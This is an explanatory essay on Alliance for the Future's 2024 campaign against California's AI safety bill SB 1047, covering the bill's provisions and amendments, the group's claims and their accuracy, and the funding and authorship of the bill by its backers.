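# Alliance for the Future's campaign against California's SB 1047

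## The bill and the group that opposed it

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that opposes limits on artificial intelligence (AI) development. In 2024, under its executive director Brian Chau, it campaigned against Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

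Three outside organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and could help draft it. Senator Scott Wiener's office named them in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

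### What the bill required in spring 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The public dispute over the bill began around the end of April, when most critics were reading the 16 April version. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or if it used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetical step, and the total number of operations is the usual measure of the computing power used to train a model.

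In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (May 2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who defended the bill, estimated that no model then released had met the first test, and that meeting it would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The only candidate he could name was a version of Meta's Llama 3 that was still in training. He defended the second test by arguing that the law was meant to cover advanced capability, and that computing power was only a proxy for it.

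The duties turned on a further term, "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if people could use it to bring about any of these harms, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
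- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on new data.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It had to follow industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a new state office. The main requirement was a written safety and security protocol, which had to give reasonable assurance that the model would lack hazardous capabilities or that the developer's safeguards would prevent anyone from using them to cause critical harm. The protocol also had to describe tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, account for modifications that other people might make later, and state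 the conditions for a shutdown. Mowshowitz stressed that developers would write these plans themselves, which is mostly right, though the bill also let the new state office add criteria. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities and then meet a second set of duties before release. It needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model's hazardous capabilities, and it had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. It also had to guard against harm from "derivative models", meaning copies of the original, modified or not, and combinations of it with other software. The act placed these duties on the original developer, not on people who merely built on its model. This was the difficult part of the bill for companies that publish open-weight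 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they would be partly responsible for copies they could no longer control.

Once the model was in use, the developer had to reassess its safeguards periodically and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Every year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

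A developer could choose to avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A model also qualified if it would trail an existing model on every relevant benchmark and not exceed it in any general capability, provided that the existing model was itself exempt or was a non-covered model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer certified the basis for its claim, again under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption before training and was wrong in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

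The state attorney general was responsible for enforcing the bill and could bring a civil suit. A court could award damages and order a shutdown. In response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it could also order the developer to delete the model. Civil penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

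AFTF made a main target of the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the bill would create inside California's Department of Technology. The division would issue guidance, review the annual certifications, publish anonymised incident reports, charge fees to cover its costs and advise the attorney general on possible violations. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when an AI emergency might justify declaring a state of emergency. The bill gave the division no power to sue or fine anyone.

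The act also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years.

### How the text changed

Legislators rewrote much of this over the summer. The table compares the April version with the June draft and the enrolled bill, which is the final text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August. The June draft is the text printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the act (2024) for a hearing on 18 June.

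| | Spring (16 April) | June (committee text, 18 June) | August (as passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing to expect the performance that this would have bought in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million; from 2027 the Frontier Model Division sets the number of operations | Same two figures; from 2027 the Government Operations Agency sets the number of operations |
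| Fine-tuned models | Always derivative, however much training was added; duties stay with the original developer | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations or more; the fine-tuner becomes the developer | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations or more, if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
| Perjury clause | Applies to the annual certification and to exemption claims | Applies to compliance certifications; the exemption is gone | None; a signed statement of compliance goes to the attorney general |
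| Frontier Model Division | In the Department of Technology | In the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | None; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves the agency's regulations |
| Attorney general's powers | Civil suit; deletion orders only after harm or an imminent threat; penalties of up to 10 percent, then 30 percent, of development cost without labour | Civil suit; same penalties; deletion and shutdown orders only after harm or an imminent threat | Civil suit for damages and injunctions; penalties of up to 10 percent, then 30 percent, of training compute cost, only for actual harm or an imminent threat |

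The drafters had the most trouble with fine-tuning. Under the April text, a company could take a modest model and train it with far more computing than its maker had used, yet the maker would still be responsible for it and the company would not. Mowshowitz called this the most serious flaw in a bill he otherwise supported. He proposed treating a model as new once the added training exceeded 25 percent of the original computing or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The version the California Legislature printed on 5 June contained a 25 percent rule. It also dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost floor, so the bill now applied only to models that were both large and expensive.

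Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure, and in its analysis it acknowledged the figure's weakness. The original developer would be responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned with nearly a third as much computing as it took to train the smallest covered model. Yet OpenAI reported that its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range. It therefore proposed letting regulators change the threshold from 2027 onwards as evidence came in. This was a real concession to the bill's critics, even though the committee called the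 bill's requirements "not onerous".

The same committee abolished the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not know whether a model was safe until it had trained the model, and could not train it until it had claimed the exemption. The first point is fair, but the second misreads the bill, since a developer without an exemption could train a covered model as long as it met the ordinary duties. The committee agreed that it was confusing to ask developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. It added that if the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether.

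The term "full shutdown" was also unclear. In April it covered copies and derivatives on all machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person", and open-source developers feared they would have to switch off copies on strangers' computers. Mowshowitz read the clause as covering only copies the developer held. The committee's text made this narrower meaning explicit by limiting the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer".

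Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. Under the April text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee changed this to a plain prohibition. It also made audits by outside firms compulsory from 2028, and the final version moved that date up to 2026.

By the end of August, the bill mainly required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, a standard used in negligence law. Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance". Developers would also have had to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols. The final text left a gap, because the definitions of a fine-tuned derivative and a new covered model both use the $10 million figure. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than that fits neither definition.

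### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to FastDemocracy's record (2024), it cleared three Senate committees that spring with no votes against it, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June, the judiciary committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July, and the appropriations committee approved it 11–3 with further amendments on 15 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, though Wiener's office had announced the result as 49–15. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

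Opposition grew from one senator in May to nine in August, even though the August text required less of developers in several respects. The Senate tallies alone cannot show whose lobbying changed those votes.

### Alliance for the Future

AFTF was a few months old when the fight over SB 1047 began. Chau announced the group in early 2024 in a manifesto in his newsletter, *From the New World*, while a scandal over political bias in Google's Gemini model was in the news. The manifesto described the group as a coalition of "entrepreneurs, technologists, and policy experts" united against an "escalating panic around AI", and named no individual founders.

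AFTF wanted the law to punish harmful acts such as fraud and identity theft, whatever tools were used, rather than regulate the tools. It argued that AI is a process, closer to statistics or a programming language than to a product, so licensing AI would amount to licensing a way of doing calculations. It also opposed new agencies and licensing schemes, which it regarded as ways for established companies to shut out competitors. It favoured open-source development, arguing that sharing a trained model saves others the cost of training one and opens the software to public scrutiny. It called AI "the free speech issue of the decade" and warned that restrictions on models with both civilian and military uses would lead to American deaths.

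SB 1047 conflicted with nearly all of these principles. It placed duties on developers before anyone had used their models to cause harm, created a new state office, and made developers partly responsible for copies of their models held by other people. An organisation with these principles would have opposed the bill however carefully it was drafted. Around the time of the launch, however, Chau indicated that he could accept a new law aimed at bad actors if the burden on ordinary users was negligible.

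The group is linked to effective accelerationism through its board. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and whose donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, as of March 2026, lists Guillaume Verdon as a board member and calls him a founder of the e/acc movement. Verdon, who runs the AI hardware company Extropic and posted on X as "Based Beff Jezos", was already on the board when the group launched. The chairman is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur with his own AI start-up, and the page mentions no role for him in e/acc. Chau kept some distance from the movement. He described it as having views on the meaning of life and the grand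 scale of humanity, and AFTF as narrower and more practical. The group and the movement shared a general direction, but there is no sign that AFTF was the movement's official arm.

Chau's published biographies are short. The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, describes him as a former machine learning engineer with a background in pure mathematics and international awards in computer science, and as the author of *From the New World*. AFTF uses almost the same words, which suggests he supplied them. During the campaign he wrote an "impact analysis" of SB 1047, while AFTF circulated a call to action against it. He has since left. The 2026 page lists him among the alumni as former executive director and calls his newsletter *AI Pluralism*.

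AFTF's size in 2024 is hard to establish. The 2026 page lists Metzger, Verdon and the political scientist Jon Askonas as board members, and the intellectual property lawyer Van Lindberg and the former congressional staffer Neil Siefring as fellows. It does not give the number of employees, and because it dates from after Chau's departure, it is weak evidence of who worked on the SB 1047 campaign. In June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee listed nineteen organisations as registered opponents, most of them trade associations, and AFTF was not among them.

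Even less information is available about AFTF's funding. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby freely and need not publish its donors' names. The manifesto ended with an appeal for donations, but neither it nor the 2026 page names a funder or gives a budget. The manifesto described the group's opponents as well-funded activists from institutions with "billions of dollars in backing".

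## What the group said the bill would do

Chau made AFTF's case against SB 1047 in a thread on X on 28 April 2024, where he called it a bill "to crush OpenAI's competitors". *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, Context Fund's collection of arguments and quotations against the bill, includes another line of his: "the most brazen attempt to hurt startups and open source yet". He also wrote that a paperwork mistake would become a felony, that developers would have to pay for their own oppression, and that the drafters had openly targeted models that could compete with OpenAI. Other well-known critics linked to the thread, and Mowshowitz answered it in May along with other objections to the bill.

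Wiener defended the bill in public shortly before the June amendments. At a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, he dismissed the accusation that tech giants had drafted it, saying the big companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill". He said he had rejected proposals to require a licence before companies could train large models, and he announced the $100 million cost floor. In an open letter, he wrote that he had always meant to let startups innovate "unimpeded" and to place requirements only on large developers at the frontier.

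Chau quoted that letter in a June essay in his newsletter, From the New World, and replied that the computing threshold was "a moving target" that would cover more companies every year. The essay is the fullest statement of his case. In it he attacks the spring version of the bill, parts of which legislators rewrote on 5 June.

### The fast track and the paperwork felony

AFTF falsely said the legislature was fast-tracking the bill. Wiener had introduced it in early February, and legislators had amended it three times before Chau's thread. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists it as a non-urgency measure, and the Assembly did not vote on it until 28 August. The *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *Washington Post* had covered the bill, but few people in the industry had been watching it, and Mowshowitz wrote that it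 got little attention until the last days of April.

The felony claim was based on a real clause, which put developers' certifications under penalty of perjury. In his June essay, Chau wrote that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". He said a developer would either risk a perjury charge by applying for an exemption or face "months to years of compliance applications". The penalty of perjury also applied to developers who did not claim an exemption, so he understated his case on that point. But neither route involved an application, since developers certified themselves and did not have to wait for approval.

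A wrong prediction would not have been perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, quotes the California standard, which requires a person to have "willfully" stated that information was true while knowing it was false. Wiener wrote in a reply to other opponents, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The certification form also allowed for uncertainty, because the text that the California Legislature printed on 16 April required a developer to include its own assessment of the risk that its safety protocol might fail.

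Chau's best evidence was a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the wider perjury law could add hundreds of thousands of dollars to county jail costs. The estimate confirms that the bill extended a felony to new documents, as stated in the official digest, but that extension does not make an honest error a crime.

Mowshowitz added that prosecutors almost never bring perjury cases, citing only a handful in California in 2022. That count is weak evidence because it appears to cover federal courts, and perjury under SB 1047 would have been a state offence. Brookings agreed that such charges are rare, but reported a more careful worry than Chau's, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against a developer. In August legislators replaced the clause with ordinary civil liability for lying to the state, though Brookings doubted that this would make much practical difference.

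### Police powers and military power

AFTF used its strongest language about the Frontier Model Division. In its call to action, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the group said the division would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Nothing in the bill supports this. Neither the division nor the attorney general could order an arrest under the bill or jail a developer for doing research, and the division could not even bring a civil suit, which the bill left to the attorney general.

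The phrase about military power may not be Chau's. Mowshowitz attributes to him an impact analysis warning that the bill would concentrate power, "even military power", in the division. But the same words appear in Context Fund's analysis, which quotes Chau only as one critic among many. Its tone is also unlike his. It grants that the bill "has good intent" and proposes research grants and narrow laws on labelling AI-generated content. Chau did include the analysis on the reading list of his June essay.

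The closest thing to military power in the April text is a provision on emergencies. The division would have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order once one had been declared. The governor commands the state's National Guard, but the division would only have advised the governor, and its guidance could not "limit, modify, or restrict" the governor's authority.

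Chau was more accurate when he complained that unelected officials could change regulatory standards. The division would have differed little from a new regulatory agency, since developers of covered models would have had to implement its guidance and pay its fees. Mowshowitz denied that it was one, arguing that it would sit inside the Department of Technology.

The June amendments gave the division more power in one respect, since it would have set the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes this discretion as "considerably constrained", because any new threshold had to reflect scientific literature and accepted national and international standards. The division could not have changed the $100 million floor.

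### The email and the malware link

Chau argued in his June essay that the bill could punish an innocent developer. In his example, a model writes a simple introductory email, and a criminal adds a link to malware and sends it. Chau said the developer could be liable for the crime because the April definition of a derivative model included "a combination of an artificial intelligence model with other software".

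The example applies only if the model is covered. Any model released by that spring would almost certainly have been below the threshold, so the maker of an email assistant built on one would have had no duties under the bill. A company that only built an email product on someone else's covered model would also have been exempt, because the April text excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from the definition of a developer.

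Even if the model is covered, the email probably does not create a derivative model, because the criminal combines malware only with the model's output. Wiring the model into an automated phishing program would fit the definition better.

The harm would also have to be very large. For a cyberattack, the bill required at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, from one incident or several related ones. An ordinary malware scam would fall far short of that, although one that shut down a power grid might not. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had made a stronger version of the argument in the spring. The FBI had put losses from internet crime at about $12.5 billion for 2023. Pope reasoned that if 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, that model would be involved in more than $500 million of damage a year. But scattered frauds are neither related incidents nor attacks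 on critical infrastructure. His argument works only if they fall under the bill's catch-all category, "other threats" of comparable severity, and a court would have to accept that many small crimes together count as one such threat.

Even then, the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and a person can write an introductory email without one. Mowshowitz conceded a flaw in this test that supports Chau's argument. The bill compared a criminal who had a covered model with one who had none. As covered models spread and made many kinds of work easier, a developer might be blamed for help that a dozen safe competing models would have given equally well. Mowshowitz proposed comparing the criminal with someone who had access to covered models already established as safe.

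If the example met all these tests, the attorney general could sue the original developer, but would still have to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, for instance by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards. The criminal would remain liable under existing law. Chau's claim that the developer "could still be held liable" could therefore be true only in an unlikely case, different from the one he described.

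Chau was right about the definition itself. In the April thread he also pointed out that a derivative model could include unlimited further training, and Jon Askonas of AFTF's board made the same point. Mowshowitz, though impatient with Chau, agreed that the definition was too broad. Brookings later confirmed that the problem remained in the 16 May version.

The June amendments fixed the part about training by making a company that heavily fine-tuned a copy responsible for it. They kept the part that Chau's email example relied on. In the text from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a copy modified after training was still a derivative, and "modified" still included combining it with other software.

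### Whether the bill would ban open source

Chau usually wrote that the bill would "target" open source. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, went further and claimed that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". AFTF's rhetoric also suggested a ban, and in August Chau wrote that earlier versions of the bill would have meant arresting researchers for publishing open models.

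Mowshowitz replied that no existing open model was covered, and that the companies likely to be affected were the size of Meta or perhaps Mistral. Some of Chau's fellow opponents agreed about the existing models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* concedes that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model", but predicts that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. The April text included an advisory committee on open-source AI, which was to consider tax credits for developers of open models too small to be covered.

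The coalition's prediction is much harder to dismiss than Ball's. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, and Brookings cites an estimate that this takes 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with current models. A developer therefore could not rely on the model's refusals and would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without them. That is easy for a weak model, but the bill would in practice have prohibited the open release of any model that could really help someone build a biological weapon, which is what the bill's supporters wanted. The two sides disagreed about whether such models would appear soon, and whether preventing their release justified the burden on everyone else.

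Open-source developers also had some reason to keep worrying about the shutdown requirement. Brookings points out that the limit added in June applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. Legislators extended it to the covered model only in the final amendments.

### OpenAI's rivals

Chau's claim that the drafters "literally" specified models capable of competing with OpenAI rested on the bill's second test for coverage, which was expected performance. The bill did not name any company. OpenAI had not released a model above the 10^26 line, so a startup could have matched GPT-4 without being covered. In June Chau described the test as applying to performance on "any of multiple unspecified benchmarks". The bill did leave the benchmarks unspecified, and the division had until July 2026 to issue guidance on them. But the test concerned general performance, so a high score on one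 benchmark would not have been enough.

His point about efficiency was better. The test's point of comparison was fixed at 2024, but training methods keep improving, so a startup that found a cheaper way to reach the same performance would have taken on the same duties as a company that had spent far more. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called this anti-competitive. Mowshowitz defended the test by arguing that capability is what matters, which is a good reason for the clause but doesn't remove its effect on competition. Legislators deleted the test in June.

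The broader charge that the bill would "permanently entrench" large companies fits poorly with how those companies behaved. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent letters as part of the industry's resistance. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. OpenAI argued that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California. Chau could not have known this in April, but it makes his original description of the bill very hard to defend.

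Anthropic was a partial exception. It had objected to an earlier version of the bill, particularly to letting the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster. After legislators narrowed that power, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it remained wary of broad enforcement and heavy reporting. Because Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors, its position is even weaker evidence of a plot to crush those competitors.

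A company may oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more, so corporate opposition does not settle whether the bill would have favored established companies. Mowshowitz accepted that it might somewhat strengthen them among companies training frontier models. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what the computing cost, while Chau spoke of "a mountain of compliance". Neither gave a figure. The company most likely to be hurt was a new one training its first covered model, because lawyers and audits would have taken a larger share of its budget. Startups that only adapted other people's models would have been affected indirectly if the bill discouraged large developers from publishing them, as Chau also argued.

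He left out the provisions meant to help smaller companies. The bill's April text required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and avoid anti-competitive conduct. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but this depended on money the legislature had not yet approved. Perry Metzger, AFTF's chairman, predicted that the bill would shut down the AI industry in California. Mowshowitz said he would happily bet against that prediction.

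### The moving threshold

In June 2024, Chau made his most testable claim, that the bill would probably apply to at least one model released within a year and to "a wide range of models in roughly four years". The most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

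The first part of the forecast was probably right. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The second part extends to about mid-2028. Mowshowitz had written that the bill would not reach a small developer "for years". The two forecasts are compatible because the developer of a model above the threshold need not be small.

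The cost floor largely answers the argument Chau based on his forecast. He reasoned that as computing got cheaper, companies spending the same amount would train ever larger models and eventually be covered. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's briefing on the amended bill, notes that the statute fixed the threshold at $100 million, while the amount of computing that sum could buy would grow. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a company could train a model of that size without being covered. Companies could still become covered by spending more, but not through falling prices alone. The committee saw the opposite danger, that models costing less than $100 million might turn out to be capable of causing critical harm and legislators would have to change the law to cover them.

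Lawmakers later went further to spare smaller companies in SB 53, the successor bill. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower", with its main duties applying only to developers that exceeded a computing threshold and had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Chau on the August amendments

In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau wrote that the final amendments had left the bill "genuinely improved in some ways", especially on criminal liability. He joked that it had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. His central objection was still that the bill punished AI research when it should have punished bad actors.

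He also claimed that the bill would now fine researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". Pillsbury (2024), another law firm, confirms that the final bill tied the maximum civil penalties to the cost of training. For a new model at the $100 million floor, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer could owe that first fine only if it had already spent ten times as much on computing. Brice reported far lower penalties, of $50,000 and $100,000. A court could also have ordered damages after a catastrophe, and those might have bankrupted almost anyone.

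Chau accused Wiener of holding back basic changes until August to control the story, when they "should have come in April". The criticism is fair about the perjury clause, which critics had attacked since the spring. But Chau ignored the June amendments, which had already addressed several of his objections.

Chau's last complaint was that legislators had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. In fact, the June text already contained both bodies, and in August legislators abolished the division and enlarged the board. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi writes that the board had a role in audit rules and computing thresholds, but that its guidance on preventing risks was no longer mandatory. Chau was right that the state would still have had a specialised AI body able to change which models the law covered.

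## What the group said about the bill's backers

AFTF also argued that the people behind SB 1047 showed what the bill was for. In his June essay in From the New World, Chau called CAIS "SBF-funded", after Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and described it as "an extremist organization". "Consequently", he wrote, "the bill is designed to harm AI research itself". Written out in full, the argument runs:

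1. Donors from the effective altruism (EA) movement fund CAIS.
2. CAIS helped to write the bill.
3. CAIS believes that AI may cause human extinction.
4. The bill therefore aims to slow AI research down, rather than to stop people from misusing AI.

The claims about money, authorship and belief are mostly true, though Chau overstated some of them. The conclusion does not follow from them.

In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Chau wrote that academics and companies had seen little reason to lobby before the bill appeared. As a result, he argued, the AI safety movement exploited "a political vacuum" and lawmakers heard one-sided accounts from CAIS. He said many of them became more optimistic about AI once they caught up with the evidence. Ball gave a similar account in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast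 Defense of SB 1047*, published in the online magazine Pirate Wires in August. He contrasted Sacramento with Washington, where he said the rhetoric calmed down after the Senate held forums with more than 150 participants from all sides. Chau quoted both articles at length in *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an essay in From the New World.

SB 1047 already had some opponents in Sacramento weeks before Chau's thread on X. For its 2 April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opposing the bill. Legislators heard months of objections before they passed it.

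The campaign used the labels "doomer", "doomersayer" and "decel" (short for "decelerationist") for people who fear catastrophe from AI or want to slow it down. These labels don't separate the two views, though a person can think AI is dangerous without wanting research to stop. Hendrycks, for example, wrote that a belief in AI's "immense potential" to benefit society drove much of his work.

### The money

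Open Philanthropy, the main EA grantmaker, got its money largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a $5,160,000 grant to the center for general support in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, and Good Ventures lists another $4,025,729 for general support that April. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy added a $1,866,559 "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations.

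The four grants total about $12.5 million, so Ball's figure of "nearly $10m" was too low. All four predate the bill. None of the grant descriptions mentions California, though two list advocacy among CAIS's activities, and an organisation can spend general support as it likes. The exit grant would have lasted until roughly the autumn of 2024, so Chau was probably right about Moskovitz when he complained in From the New World that August that "Doomer billionaires" were paying CAIS's salaries. However, the bill's formal co-sponsor was the CAIS Action Fund, and these grants went to its parent.

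The phrase "SBF-funded," which Chau used in June 2024 as if Bankman-Fried were still a patron, is accurate only about the past. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to a court motion in which the bankrupt exchange sought details of the payments. FTX collapsed that November, more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

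Ball traced the connection between Wiener and EA further back, to housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more home building. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time the group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. The senator and EA donors therefore had allies in common, but this is weak evidence of where he got his views on AI, since many people want more housing in San Francisco.

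### Who wrote the bill

According to the people involved, Wiener went to CAIS for help. Hendrycks wrote in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that the senator asked the Action Fund for technical suggestions and co-sponsorship in the winter of 2023–24. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA-aligned careers organisation, that Wiener had become interested through conversations in San Francisco. Wiener then published an "intent bill", a statement of goals, before he looked for partners. According to Calvin, the three co-sponsors later put "additional technical meat on the bones", while Wiener stayed closely involved in the details.

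Both men had a reason to give Wiener the credit, because a bill looks better as a senator's idea than as a lobby group's. But even Ball wrote that Wiener turned to CAIS. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources from his own side, gave much the same account in Astral Codex Ten and credited the co-sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. CAIS plainly helped to draft the bill, but Ball went further and wrote that CAIS drafted it "in all but name". After the veto, Chau wrote in From the New World that CAIS had "written" it. Both descriptions leave out Wiener's outline, the other two co-sponsors and the committees that rewrote the text over the summer.

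Hendrycks exaggerated in the other direction when he denied that people "focused on distant future scenarios" had drafted the bill. He heads an organisation known for its warning about human extinction, so his denial is hard to accept unless he meant that the danger was close.

Ball also emphasized the Action Fund's creation. In an earlier Pirate Wires article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) quotes Calvin as saying that CAIS set up the fund "partially" because Wiener had contacted it, and that CAIS wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". Ball's version of the quotation also mentions inquiries from other policymakers. Creating a separate fund is not unusual, since American law limits how much a charity may lobby and many charities have a separate lobbying arm.

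Gorrell's main finding was more damaging. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools seemed suited to producing the audit data that the bill would require. Hendrycks then announced that he would divest, and Alexander estimated that the shares he gave up were worth about $20 million. Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest until he divested, but it fits poorly with Chau's theory, because a company that sells safety tools to AI developers needs them to keep developing AI.

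### From the backers' beliefs to the bill's purpose

Chau had good evidence about CAIS's beliefs. TIME reported that CAIS published a statement in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement included no estimate of how likely extinction is. But Hendrycks put his "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 80 percent, according to the journalist Tim Lee, whom Chau quoted after the veto.

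Someone who believes that might well want research to slow down. Whether SB 1047 would have slowed it depends on the duties in the bill, and a court would have applied the same text no matter who had proposed it.

One clause does support Chau. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it in February, already prohibited starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That rule restricts research before anyone has misused a model. But the harms the bill covered were largely cases of misuse, and only the item on models acting autonomously matches the fear that AI itself will escape human control.

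The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a neutral account, described the bill as looking "principally to the development process" to prevent such harms. Chau treated regulating research and preventing misuse as rival aims, but the bill regulated research in order to prevent misuse. AFTF preferred to punish the people who misuse AI. This is a serious disagreement about method, and it can be debated without knowing who funds CAIS.

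Motives matter more where a law leaves decisions for later. The spring version of the bill left guidance to the Frontier Model Division, and Ball warned that people who draft a law are often well placed to get jobs enforcing it. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about stopping a first step toward stricter rules. That concern had some basis. Calvin acknowledged that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licensing or strict liability, and Ball noted that CAIS had proposed strict rules for models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. But CAIS backed a bill much weaker than its own proposal, so its beliefs are a poor guide to what the bill required.

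The co-sponsors also had different motives. Alexander cheerfully admitted the EA connection, but wrote that Economic Security California Action "isn't part of our conspiracy". He described it as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely and had come up with the CalCompute cluster. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that it was time to "hold Big Tech accountable". The third co-sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation founded by teenagers. Chau's reasoning would make the bill both a plan to slow research and a progressive attack on corporate power.

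### The claim that supporters changed their story

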